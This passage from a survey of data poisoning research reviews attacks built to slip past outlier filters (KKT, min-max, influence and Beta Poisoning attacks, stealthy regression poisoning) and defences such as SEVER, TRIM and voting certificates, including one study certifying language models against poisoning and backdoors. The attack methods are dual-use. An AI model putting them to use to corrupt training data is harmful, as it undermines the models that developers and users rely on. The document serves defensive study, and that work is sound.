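The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the clean examples. Their gradients must have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, for every set of parameters the model might use, and their average gradient must be within σ√ε of the true average. With probability at least 90%, SEVER then returns parameters from which no small adjustment can reduce the true loss at a rate above a constant times σ√ε, plus a term for imperfect training. The number of features again doesn't appear in the bound.

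For a convex loss, this means the model's loss is close to the lowest possible. It means much less for a neural network, because small adjustments can fail to improve a bad model too. The result for linear classifiers with hinge loss is also fairly weak, with an excess loss of order ε^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. That is 0.42 when 3% of the data is poisoned and still 0.23 when 0.3% is.

The experiments gave better results than these bounds might suggest. Diakonikolas and colleagues compared SEVER with filters based on distance, loss or the overall size of the gradient, and with RANSAC, which fits many random subsamples and keeps the best fit. The poison ranged from 0.5% to 10% of the clean data. One task was to predict the activity of drug molecules from 410 features, using 3,084 training examples. With 10% poison, SEVER's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for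 the alternatives and 1.23 without poison. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence, because they removed mainly good data.

The researchers then trained spam classifiers on 4,137 Enron emails, poisoning the data with Koh and colleagues' attack algorithm under 96 different settings. With 1% poison, SEVER's highest error rate across these settings was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other methods. The error rate without poison was 3%.

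With 3% poison, SEVER's error stayed at or below 7% in 42 of 48 attacks but was much higher in the other six, reaching 13.5%. In these six, the first model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly and by a wide enough margin that their hinge loss was zero. Their gradients were therefore also zero, so SEVER did not detect them. After SEVER removed other poisoned points, the retrained model misclassified these emails, which made them detectable. Filtering for three rounds instead of two reduced the error in all six attacks to 7.4% or less.

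These tests may overstate how well SEVER would work in practice. Diakonikolas and colleagues selected the attack settings that hurt SEVER most, but they didn't design a new attack around its scoring rule. They added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded. They also used the true amount of poison, which a real defender wouldn't know, to decide how many points to remove. The Enron data have more features (5,116) than emails, so the theory, which requires a large enough sample, offers little support there.

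### Outvoting a small group

A bound on average loss protects a small group of inputs barely better than it protects a single chosen input. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clean examples are emails in one particular language, and all 100 are legitimate. An attacker with a 3% budget can add 300 points, but adds only 150, all ordinary emails in that language labeled as spam.

The training data now contain 250 emails from the group, 150 labelled as spam and 100 as legitimate. As with the product reviews, the data would look the same if the 150 were genuine and the 100 were poisoned, so they can't show which explanation is true. A filter that ignores the labels has no basis for rejecting any of the emails, and one that removes emails with the minority label will remove the genuine ones.

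*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) proves a general limit for learners that decide how to classify each group using only the examples from that group. If n data points come from k groups, at least one group has no more than n/k points, and an attacker needs at most that many to outvote it. For 50,000 examples in 100 groups, that is at most 500 points, or 1%. Under this attack, such a learner has less than a one-half chance of returning the same model as it would from clean data.

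The theorem covers nearest-neighbour methods and some linear models with many parameters, but there is only suggestive evidence that it applies to neural networks. Jagielski and colleagues therefore tested real attacks. Their attacker can't see the training data or the model's parameters but has a separate dataset of the same kind. The attacker trains a network on this dataset, uses the network's internal representation to sort the examples into 100 clusters, and chooses one cluster. The poison consists of examples from that cluster with a wrong label.

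The experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, used 25,000 training images and a large pre-trained network. The attack added as many poisoned images as the cluster had clean ones in the training set, about 180 on average. Error rose by an average of 62 percentage points in the five worst-affected clusters and by 1.3 points outside the clusters. On 7,000 photographs of faces, about 38 poisoned images raised error by 39 points in the five worst-affected clusters and by 2.9 points elsewhere. The attack was less effective on film reviews, where error rose by 13 points when the number of poisoned reviews matched the cluster's size and by 30 points when it was twice that.

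These figures describe the most vulnerable clusters, and other groups may be harder to attack. Even with twice as much poison as clean data, no group's accuracy fell to zero. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) likewise found that vulnerability varied widely among groups in the Adult census data, even with stronger attacks.

Jagielski and colleagues also tested SEVER and TRIM; TRIM repeatedly discards the points with the highest loss and retrains. They gave both defences the exact number of poisoned points. The table shows the rise in error, in percentage points, for four clusters of face photographs when the number of poisoned points was twice the cluster's size.

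| Cluster | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

Both defences helped in most of these cases, but neither was reliable. In a small artificial example with 20 genuine points in the attacked group and 30 poisoned ones, TRIM removed genuine points and made the attack more effective. In another test on the face data, activation clustering, a filter that looks for suspicious clusters inside a trained network, found all the poison, but it discarded 26% of the training set and the error in the attacked group barely improved.

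A developer could look for such attacks with a carefully labelled validation set that includes enough examples from each group. The theorem doesn't apply to this check, because it covers only automatic defences without human input. But the developer would have to know which groups an attacker might choose, and 100 clusters found by a network may not match any category a person would think to check.

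### Certificates from majority votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the influence of each training point instead of trying to identify poison. The defender divides the training data into k separate parts and trains one model on each. All k models classify each input, and the class predicted most often is the final output.

A rule assigns each training point to a part using only the point itself, so adding or deleting a point affects only one part, one model and at most one vote. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort the examples and fix the random seeds.

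If class c wins with n_c votes, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same after any ρ insertions or deletions, where

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over other classes c′ of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The formula divides by 2 because switching one vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. The term 1[c′ < c] equals 1 if c′ comes before c in the list of classes, and 0 otherwise. It accounts for ties, which go to the class that comes first.

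Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 30 votes for cat, 14 for dog and 6 for frog, and ties go to the class listed first. Then ρ = (30 − 14)/2 = 8. Eight poisoned points could at worst produce a 22–22 tie, which cat wins, while nine could make the result 23–21 for dog. Replacing an existing point counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the guarantee covers four replacements.

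The certificate requires no assumptions about the distribution of clean data or what the poison looks like. The defender can calculate it from the data as received, poisoned or not. If the attacker made at most eight changes, the models would have given the same answer without them. Unlike the minimax bound, the certificate applies to a single input, so it covers targeted attacks. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

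The disadvantage is that each model sees only a small part of the data. No certificate can exceed k/2, so strong guarantees require many parts, but smaller parts produce less accurate models. Levine and Feizi report these results:

| Dataset | Parts (k) | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
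| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

The last column counts only images that the vote classifies correctly. The method works well on MNIST because handwritten digits can be learned from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, nine changes amount to 0.018% of the 50,000 training images, whereas a 3% attack would add 1,500. Using more parts worsened both the accuracy and the certificate.

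The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. The defender can then learn features from all the images without their labels and divide up only the labels. With 1,000 parts, this version certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with 89% accuracy.

Voting doesn't solve the problem of small groups. If an attacker can change the answer for an input by adding 150 points, a valid certificate for that input must be below 150. For an input from a rare group, the certificate would probably be much lower, since many of the models would have seen few or no examples from that group.

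*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends this method with overlapping training sets. This raises the share of certified test images by up to 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs, without reducing accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still describes voting among models trained on separate parts of the data as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

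Mohgaonkar and colleagues' own improvement applies to changed labels. The original formula assumes that one poisoned point can always flip a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic, so they calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. In the cat example, if flipping any model's vote took at least five changed labels, an attacker would need at least 45 to flip nine votes, and the certificate would rise from 8 to 44. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this calculation certified up to 26.5% more changed labels for the median test image than 1,000 parts without it. The main experiments used a mathematical idealisation of very wide neural networks, so ordinary networks may not do as well.

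Data with few labels are harder to divide. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), simple voting with 100 parts reduced accuracy on a network of linked records to just over 20%. Also learning from unlabelled data generally restored accuracy to 70–80%. But when an attacker could change both labels and links, the method offered almost no usable guarantee against even one change.

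In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply voting to language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many differences in wording are harmless, so requiring every token to stay the same would be too strict. They therefore also certify that an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. In tests where a model issued commands to other software, they could certify this against attackers who changed up to 0.5% of the training data. Voting also reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

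The main burden of voting methods is running the models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that these methods may need to store thousands of models and run all of them for every prediction. When generating text, the defender has to run them all again for each token. Ghitu and Wicker cut the delay substantially by fine-tuning only part of each model, but this weakened the guarantees.

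## Experiments on linear classifiers

Certificates can rule out serious damage on some image datasets, but they are too loose to be much use for text, where the practical way to test an outlier filter is to attack it. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for linear classifiers, and the results depend heavily on whether the attacker planned for the filter.

### Attacks that ignore the filter

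Early work on poisoning mostly studied how much damage an attacker could do to a learning algorithm when nothing cleans the data first. The strongest of these attacks solve a bilevel problem, which is one optimisation inside another. The attacker searches for the poisoned points that make the model do worst on separate clean examples, and the inner problem is the defender's training on the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker can approximate a solution by repeatedly moving each poisoned point slightly in the direction that raises the loss and retraining the model. The only limit on a point is the range of values each feature can take.

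*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested whether filters could stop such attacks. The first example was two-dimensional, with 50 clean points and all values limited to between −4 and 4. The attack moved one poisoned point away from the clean data until it reached the edge of the permitted square. The point shifted the classifier's boundary a great deal, but it lay far from the genuine points with the same label.

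Their defence requires trusted data. The defender fits a separate detector to the trusted examples of each class, sets a threshold that, for example, 99% of them would pass, and applies it to new data. This filter removes little from a clean dataset and can remove any amount of poison, whereas a rule that discards a flat 5% of the data can't remove more than that.

Paudice and colleagues tried five detectors on spam emails and handwritten 1s and 7s. The table gives the test error, in per cent, with and without one of these detectors, which scores each point by its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example.

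| Poisoning rate | Spam, no filter | Spam, filter | Digits, no filter | Digits, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.2 | 11.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 16.0 | 11.4 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 17.4 | 11.4 | 21.0 | 7.0 |
| 20% | 19.5 | 11.4 | 39.1 | 7.0 |

On the spam data, the filtered error is the same at every poisoning rate, which suggests that the filter caught all the poison. Some poison got through on the digits, but the filter still prevented about nine-tenths of the damage at the highest rate.

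Most of the other detectors gave similar results. The exception was local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. It did best on spam and worst on digits, where the error reached 15.5% at one threshold. Paudice and colleagues think it did poorly on digits because each digit has 784 features, and density is hard to estimate accurately in high-dimensional data.

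The defender in these experiments had as much trusted data as training data (200 emails of each kind, or 800 digits), and could have trained on the trusted data instead. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that this kind of poison stands out from clean data than evidence that filtering is the best response to it.

Random label flips were weaker than the optimised attack but harder to catch, and they did more damage once the defender used a filter. With 20% poison on the spam data, random flips raised error to 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one, while the optimised attack raised it to 19.5% without a filter and 11.6% with the same filter. Paudice and colleagues conclude that attackers must trade damage against detectability, and that researchers should take detection into account when they design attacks.

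### Poison that looks normal in a group

Koh and colleagues also found that none of the earlier attacks they tried could get past their five filters. They then built three attacks that could, using two ideas: concentrating the poison in a few places, and searching for the most harmful points inside the feasible set.

An attacker can completely defeat the nearest-neighbour filter by concentrating the poisoned points in one place. In the earlier sensor example, the filter passes six false readings of 50 because each has five neighbours at distance zero. If there were only five, each would score about 40, because its fifth-nearest neighbour would be a genuine reading.

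Koh and colleagues expect concentration to help against the SVD and loss filters too. A large enough cluster can pull the SVD filter's main directions towards itself. When the loss filter's model is trained, fitting one odd point reduces the training loss only a little, but fitting one of 100 identical points fits them all, which reduces the loss much more.

The distance and slab filters are harder to fool this way because they depend on class centroids, which 3% poison can hardly move.

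### Why two locations are enough

Bunching the poison together might be expected to weaken an attack. Koh and colleagues prove that it doesn't for two common kinds of linear classifier. One is logistic regression, and the other is the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss and a penalty on large parameters. Their theorem has two conditions:

- The defender discards every point outside a fixed feasible set, then finds the parameters that minimise the average loss plus the penalty.
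- The feasible set for each class is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points contains only permitted points.

If a set of poisoned points then makes the defender learn parameters θ, the attacker can produce the same θ with no more points, placed at only two locations, one in each class.

SVM training stops at the parameters where the gradients of all the examples and the penalty add up to zero. The penalty ensures that only one set of parameters meets this condition. A poisoned point that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin has a gradient of zero, so the attacker can leave it out. Every other poisoned point has a gradient of −yx, so the poison in each class affects the model only through the sum of its x values.

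Suppose an attacker uses three points with the label +1, at (4, 0), (1, 5) and (1, 1). Their average is (2, 2), so three copies of (2, 2) have the same sum, (6, 6), and therefore the same effect. If the feasible set is convex, it must also contain (2, 2). The original points all fall short of the margin, so their average does too.

In logistic regression, the size of a point's gradient depends on how well the model fits it, so the new location is a weighted average. The theorem may also require a fractional number of copies, which a real attacker would have to round. The theorem extends to any loss of the form c(−y θ·x) in which c is convex, increasing and twice differentiable and the ratio c″/c′ never increases. For an SVM with k classes, k(k − 1) locations are enough, which is 90 for the ten digits.

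The distance, slab, loss and SVD filters all have convex feasible sets, and concentrated poison passes the nearest-neighbour filter anyway. The theorem assumes a fixed filter, but the defender fits these filters to data that include the poison. Koh and colleagues argue that this usually helps the attacker, because concentrating the poisoned points tends to make them look more normal. A defender could delete duplicates, but an attacker can evade this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

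The theorem also makes the search much easier. On the Enron data, an attacker with a 3% budget can add 124 poisoned emails with 5,116 features each, and must choose about 634,000 numbers. Placing the emails at only two locations reduces this to about 10,000.

### Searching inside the feasible set

Placing poisoned points close together doesn't get them past the distance and slab filters, so Koh and colleagues search for the poison that causes the highest test loss while still passing those filters. To simplify the problem, they assume that the filters remove no clean points. This assumption favours the defender, since a more ambitious attacker might place poison so that the filters discard valuable clean data.

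Moving the poison also moves the centroids, so the attacker can alternate between improving the poison and refitting the filters. At 3% poison, refitting adds only a few percentage points to the test error. The effect is larger at 30%, where one of the attacks on MNIST-1-7 raised error by 1.1 points without refitting and by 7.5 points with it. Steinhardt and colleagues had already raised error by 39 points at that rate with a more specialised method, so this kind of search can miss much stronger attacks.

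Text poses another difficulty because word counts must be whole numbers. The attacker searches over fractional counts, then rounds each one up or down at random so that it stays the same on average. Rounding pushes points outwards, so a point that was safely inside the distance filter's limit may end up outside it. Suppose the search produces an email with a count of 0.1 for each of 1,000 words. Its distance from an empty email is √(1,000 × 0.01), or about 3.2. After rounding, about 100 words have a count of 1 and the rest have 0, so the distance is about 10.

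Koh and colleagues therefore apply the limit to the expected squared distance after rounding, which they can write as a set of linear constraints. They also include two or three copies of each rounded email, because separately rounded emails can end up far apart and lose the benefit of concentration.

### The influence attack

The influence attack improves on the earlier gradient-based attacks. It starts with two poisoned points, one in each class, and calculates how the test loss L would change if each point x moved slightly. Up to a constant factor, that gradient is

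−gᵀ H⁻¹ (∂²ℓ / ∂θ ∂x)

Here g is the gradient of the test loss with respect to the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters shift for a given push. The last term describes how the push from x changes as x moves. The attacker moves each point in the direction that raises the test loss. If a point leaves the feasible set, the attacker replaces it with the nearest feasible point.

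The hinge loss is piecewise linear, so it has zero curvature almost everywhere, and the formula gives poor directions. Koh and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version. The attack is still slow because of the calculations with H, and it can get stuck at a local optimum.

### Decoy parameters and the KKT attack

In the other two attacks, the attacker first chooses a model for the defender to learn. Koh and colleagues call its parameters decoy parameters. A good decoy has a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data. Without the low loss, the defender's training would produce some other model, and a small amount of poison couldn't change that.

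Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary model has an average loss of 0.10 on the clean data and the decoy has 0.13. The attacker adds 3% poison, which has a loss of 2 under the ordinary model and 0.2 under the decoy. The total loss is then 0.10 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.16 for the ordinary model and 0.13 + 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.136 for the decoy, so training selects the decoy. If the decoy's clean loss were 0.20, its total would be 0.206 and the attack would fail.

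The successful poison in this example has a low loss under the final model, so a defender who looks for badly fitted points after training would overlook it.

To find decoys, Koh and colleagues selected test examples by their loss, flipped their labels, added several copies of them to the clean data, and trained a model on the result. They produced 99 candidates for Enron by varying the loss threshold and the number of copies. They then dropped any candidate that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, which left 48.

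The KKT attack then looks for poison that would make the defender learn a given decoy. Its name comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of an optimisation problem. For an SVM, the attacker needs the gradients of the clean data, the poison and the penalty to add up to zero at the decoy, and so tries to minimise

‖g_c − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ + λθ_decoy‖²

where g_c is the average gradient of the clean data at the decoy, x₊ and x₋ are the two poisoned locations, ε₊ and ε₋ are the amounts of poison at each, and λ is the strength of the penalty. For any fixed split between the two locations, this is a convex problem that standard software can solve quickly. Koh and colleagues try seven splits for each decoy. They also require the poison to have a low loss under the decoy, so that the loss filter will accept it if the attack succeeds.

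An attack that aimed for a very harmful decoy and fell short sometimes did more damage than one that reached a milder decoy.

### The min-max attack

The min-max attack builds on the 2017 algorithm, which repeatedly adds the feasible point with the highest loss to produce both a certificate and an attack. When there is little poison, that algorithm can choose points that the final model never fits. These points barely hurt the model's performance on clean data, and the loss filter can easily remove them.

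Koh and colleagues also require each poisoned point to have a loss of at most 0.25 under the decoy model. The attacker then chooses points that the current model fits badly and the decoy fits well, which pull training towards the decoy. With the loss filter in place, adding this requirement raised the test error on Enron from 10.0% to 23.7%.

### Results on text and images

In these experiments, the defender fits each filter to the poisoned data and discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class. The attacker adds up to 3% poison without knowing which of the five filters the defender will use. Koh and colleagues ran every filter separately against each attack and counted only the smallest increase in error. The table gives the results with 3% poison when the filters were not refitted during the search.

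| Attack | Enron test error (%) | IMDB test error (%) | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 11.9 | – |
| Influence | 18.3 | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5 | 27.8 | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7 | 29.2 | 28 minutes |

With refitting, the influence attack's test error on Enron rose above 20%, close to that of the other two attacks. The ranking is uncertain because the KKT and min-max attacks differ by about 12 of the 1,035 test emails on Enron, and random rounding adds some noise. The difference in speed is much clearer, with the KKT attack running over 600 times as fast as the influence attack, even though only the influence attack used a graphics processor.

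The improvements over earlier methods made the attacks much more effective. An influence attack without concentration, the smoothed loss or the allowance for rounding never raised the error on Enron above 10%. Label flipping with examples that the attacker chose from the test set was also much less effective than the new attacks. Flipped labels may be harder to detect than poison optimised without regard to the filter, as Paudice and colleagues found, but an attacker who controls the features and plans for the filter can do more harm than either method.

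The influence attack had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7, in line with the 2017 certificates. On Dogfish, it raised error from 1% to 5% with 1% poison and to 8% with 3%, although Steinhardt and colleagues had considered both image datasets safe at these rates in their 2017 study. Their bound applies to training loss, which may explain the difference. Dogfish has more features than training images, so test error can rise without much change in training loss.

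The min-max attack also works with more than two classes, because it can choose each poisoned point's label as it runs. With 3% poison, it raised the error of an SVM on all ten MNIST digits from 7.5% to 13.7%. A dataset can therefore resist poisoning in one task and be vulnerable in another.

These results make some filters look better than they are. The attacker keeps the poison within the limits of several filters at once, so a defender who uses only the nearest-neighbour filter still benefits from the limits set by the others. Koh and colleagues found that the attacks would have been just as effective if the attacker could have ignored the nearest-neighbour and SVD filters. The distance filter is essential because it limits how far the poison can lie from the clean data. The slab filter reduced the damage by a few points on every dataset, and the loss filter did the same on Enron.

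### How 3% of the data can cost 20 points

The damage on Enron is about seven times the amount of poison. Koh and colleagues trace this kind of amplification to the loss function.

Suppose the best possible model misclassifies 100 of the 4,137 clean emails and, at worst, all 124 poisoned ones, for a total of 224 errors. A learner that chose the model with the fewest errors on the combined data would therefore make at most 224. Even if all of those were on clean emails, the attacker would have added only 124 errors, raising the error rate on clean emails by 3 percentage points.

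An SVM minimises the hinge loss instead, which has no upper limit, so training accepts many ordinary mistakes to reduce the loss on one extreme poisoned email. With thousands of features, the distance filter is too loose to prevent this.

Minimising the number of errors directly is computationally hard in general. Koh and colleagues suggest that a loss with an upper limit might be a workable compromise. Such a loss isn't convex, though, so an attacker could try to lead training into a bad local minimum.

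They are more sceptical of better detectors, such as a neural network that learns what realistic data look like, because even a perfect model of the clean data can't always stop an attacker from shifting the average with plausible points.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacks by Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the test data, and they use it directly. The influence attack follows the gradient of the test loss, the decoys come from relabelled test examples, and the attacker keeps the candidates that do the most damage on the test set. A real spammer would have to use similar emails instead and might do less damage. The error rates in the table therefore show what is possible but are not forecasts of real attacks.

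The researchers also tested attackers who were wrong about how the defender trains the model. In one test, the defender made a single pass through the data instead of finding the exact minimum. In another, the defender used the logistic loss while the attacker had planned for the hinge loss. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter prevented much of the damage.

This gives defenders a reason to include the loss filter, but the advantage depends on the attacker making mistakes. Koh and colleagues advise attackers to allow for such mistakes by choosing poison with an even lower loss. They don't measure how much harm that poison would do.

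Koh and colleagues varied the defender's penalty on large parameters from a tenth of the value the attacker expected to ten times that value. A stronger penalty limits the influence of any one example, but against the distance filter, the same poison generally did more damage when the penalty was stronger. They argue that a more constrained model can't fit both the poison and the clean data well, so it makes more mistakes on the clean data. With the weakest penalty, the influence attack produced less than 10% error, but the min-max attack still produced 22%. A stronger penalty can help the loss filter detect poison, however, so the best setting depends on which filter the defender uses.

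### Beta Poisoning

*The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Vascon and colleagues, 2021) proposes Beta Poisoning, an attack that needs much less information. The attacker needs only a separate dataset of the same kind as the defender's training data, without access to that data or the model.

The attacker chooses a target class and places poison where examples of that class are most common, but labels it as another class. To create each poisoned point, the attacker does the following:

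1. Select some random examples of the target class, called prototypes.
2. Add them together with weights β₁, β₂ and so on, which start as random numbers between 0 and 1.
3. Estimate how densely the target class is packed around the resulting point.
4. Adjust the weights to increase that density, keep every feature within its permitted range, and repeat until the density stops improving.

The density estimate is the average of exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / h) over the attacker's examples xᵢ of the target class, where h is the average distance between pairs of those examples. The attacker adjusts one weight per prototype instead of one number per feature and does not need to retrain a model.

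The poisoning method of Cinà and colleagues does almost the opposite of what bilevel attacks do. In a two-dimensional example, they show that the most harmful place for a poisoned point is far from where their method puts it. The method still works well enough because linear classifiers perform poorly on data that no straight boundary can separate. On SVMs trained on pairs of MNIST digits, it did about as much damage as the slower bilevel attack, or more when the penalty on large parameters was weak.

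Cinà and colleagues found that weaker penalties made classifiers more vulnerable, whereas Koh and colleagues found the reverse. The studies used different attacks and mostly different data. A defender can conclude at most that no setting of the penalty is safe in general.

Beta Poisoning is hard for ordinary distance filters to catch. In the earlier example, with 100 independent features and class centroids 4 apart, a typical clean point is about 10 from its own centroid. A poisoned point at the centre of the opposite class is only 4 from the centroid of its labelled class, so a distance filter would rate it more normal than almost any genuine point. The slab filter has a better chance of catching the poison because it is well out of place along the line between the centroids.

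### Filters made for one attack

Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, noticed that the poisoned points lie unusually close to each other and to the mean of the target class. They designed four filters to detect this pattern and tested them on pairs of classes with 20% poison. The table gives the percentage of all points, clean and poisoned, that each filter classified correctly.

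| Filter | Points it flags as poison | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN proximity | Those unusually close to their neighbours | 100 | 100 |
| Mean distance threshold | Those within a set distance of the other class's mean | 100 | 100 |
| Clustering | The group closest to the other class's mean | 100 | 99.2 |
| Neighbourhood comparison | Those whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label from a wider group | 83.0 | 89.7 |

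The kNN proximity filter removes points that are too close together, the reverse of the usual nearest-neighbour rule, which removes isolated points. A defender could use both, and an attacker would then have to match the spacing of genuine data instead of packing the poison together. The neighbourhood comparison caught nearly all the poison, but on MNIST almost half the points it flagged were clean.

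The perfect scores are less impressive because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which points are poisoned. On both datasets, the proximity filter needed a threshold between about 3 and 5, and other values missed poison or removed clean data. The two filters that measure distance to the other class's mean also require knowing which class the attacker is targeting, though a defender could run them once for each class.

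Gulciftci and Gursoy tested the filters only against the original attack with its default settings, and they leave attacks designed to evade the filters to future work. Their results, like those of Paudice and colleagues, therefore show only how filters perform against attackers who didn't plan for them.

In the example with 100 features, the attacker could adapt by adding random noise to the poisoned points so that they were as spread out as genuine members of the target class. The poison would then have normal spacing and lie about 10 from the target class's mean. Genuine points of the other class lie about 10.8 from that mean, and distances in both groups typically vary by about 0.7, so no threshold would cleanly separate the two groups.

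The noise might not weaken the attack much. As long as the poisoned points stay on the wrong side of the margin, an SVM responds to their sum, and random noise largely cancels out in a sum. The poison would then closely resemble ordinary examples with flipped labels, which Paudice and colleagues found hard to detect. But Cinà and colleagues expect flipped examples to do less damage when they lie outside the densest regions. Evasion would also be harder on datasets such as MNIST, where the classes are further apart and a mislabelled point stands out more.

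## Experiments on regression, sensor and tabular data

Regression models predict a number, such as a dose or a price, instead of a class. An attacker can therefore change each label by any amount, whereas changing a classifier's label means swapping one class for another. Many slightly wrong labels can then do as much damage as a few extreme ones.

Suppose a model predicts weekly doses of a medicine, and the real doses vary around its predictions with a standard deviation of 10 mg. An attacker who supplies 20% of the records enters each dose 10 mg above the model's prediction, which raises the average prediction by 2 mg. About one in six genuine records is at least 10 mg above its prediction, so none of the false records looks odd.

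Regression training usually minimises the mean squared error. Under this loss, a point pulls on the fitted line in proportion to its distance from the line, so ten false records one standard deviation away pull about as hard as one record ten standard deviations away. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* argues that adding the extra records may take an attacker very little extra effort. Industrial sensors often come from a few suppliers and share vulnerabilities, so an attacker who can take over one can take over many.

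### TRIM and the first regression attacks

The early attacks were not designed to hide in this way. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues presented what they call the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, two years before the work on small groups of inputs. They scaled every feature and response to between 0 and 1 and let the attacker choose any values in that range.

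Their strongest attack, OptP, solves the same kind of bilevel problem as the attacks on classifiers, but can adjust the response as well as the features. A faster attack, StatP, draws points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data and rounds their features to 0 or 1. It then gets the model's prediction for each point and sets the response to the opposite extreme.

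One test used records of patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The model predicted each patient's dose from demographic details, genes and other medicines. When poison made up 20% of the training data, OptP changed the predicted dose by at least 93% for three-quarters of patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. With 8% poison, the predicted dose changed by 75% for half of the patients.

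Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM as a defence. The defender states how many of the training points are genuine, n, and then does the following:

1. Fit a model to n points chosen at random.
2. Measure how far every training point is from the model's prediction.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the loss stops falling.

The researchers also prove a bound for the best possible choice of n points. Its total squared error can't exceed the clean model's on the genuine data, because the genuine data are one of the possible choices. If ε is the ratio of poisoned to genuine points, at least (1 − ε)n of the chosen points must be genuine. Without a penalty on large coefficients, the average error on those genuine points is therefore at most 1/(1 − ε) times the clean model's error. If poison makes up 20% of all the data, ε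 is 25% and the factor is 1.33.

TRIM can stop at a local optimum, so it may not find the best choice. The bound also leaves out up to a quarter of the genuine points in this example, which might include every patient with a rare gene, and the model's error on those points could be very large.

In the experiments, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the clean model's. The other defences were much less reliable. On house prices, the OptP attack raised the error of ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, to 60 times its clean value. Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight than squared error does, more than tripled this poisoned error. RONI, which rejects points that reduce accuracy on a validation set, raised it by 18%. RANSAC lowered it, but only to 4.7 times the clean value.

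TRIM had two advantages in these tests. It received the true number of poisoned points, and the attacker had designed OptP for a model with no defence. Jagielski and colleagues describe their poison as similar in distribution to the clean data, but *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks* points out that defences can detect these attacks by rejecting extreme values.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) introduces an attack that needs no access to the real training data and applies it to a medical task. The attack moves labels to one of two thresholds. The paper's defence worked well against this and earlier attacks on 26 datasets, but the same limitation applies, since none of these attackers was trying to remain undetected.

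### Balancing damage against detection

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026) give the attacker two objectives: to raise the model's error and to avoid detection. They reason that a defender who notices the poison may throw away the whole dataset, and the attack then achieves nothing. The attacker chooses poison to maximise

α × (error on clean validation data) − (1 − α) × R

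where R measures the risk of detection. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1 mostly about stealth.

The obvious choice for R would be the poison's error under the clean model, but that would pull the points onto the clean line, where they do almost no harm. The researchers instead draw two lines parallel to the clean one, a distance σ above and below it, where σ is the standard deviation of the clean data's errors. R is the product of the poison's losses under these two lines. For a single point at distance r from the clean line, this is proportional to

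(r² − σ²)²

which is zero when the point lies exactly σ away. For a batch of points, R is zero only if they all lie on the same one of the two lines. The stealthiest poison therefore sits where many genuine points do, but pushes the model in one direction.

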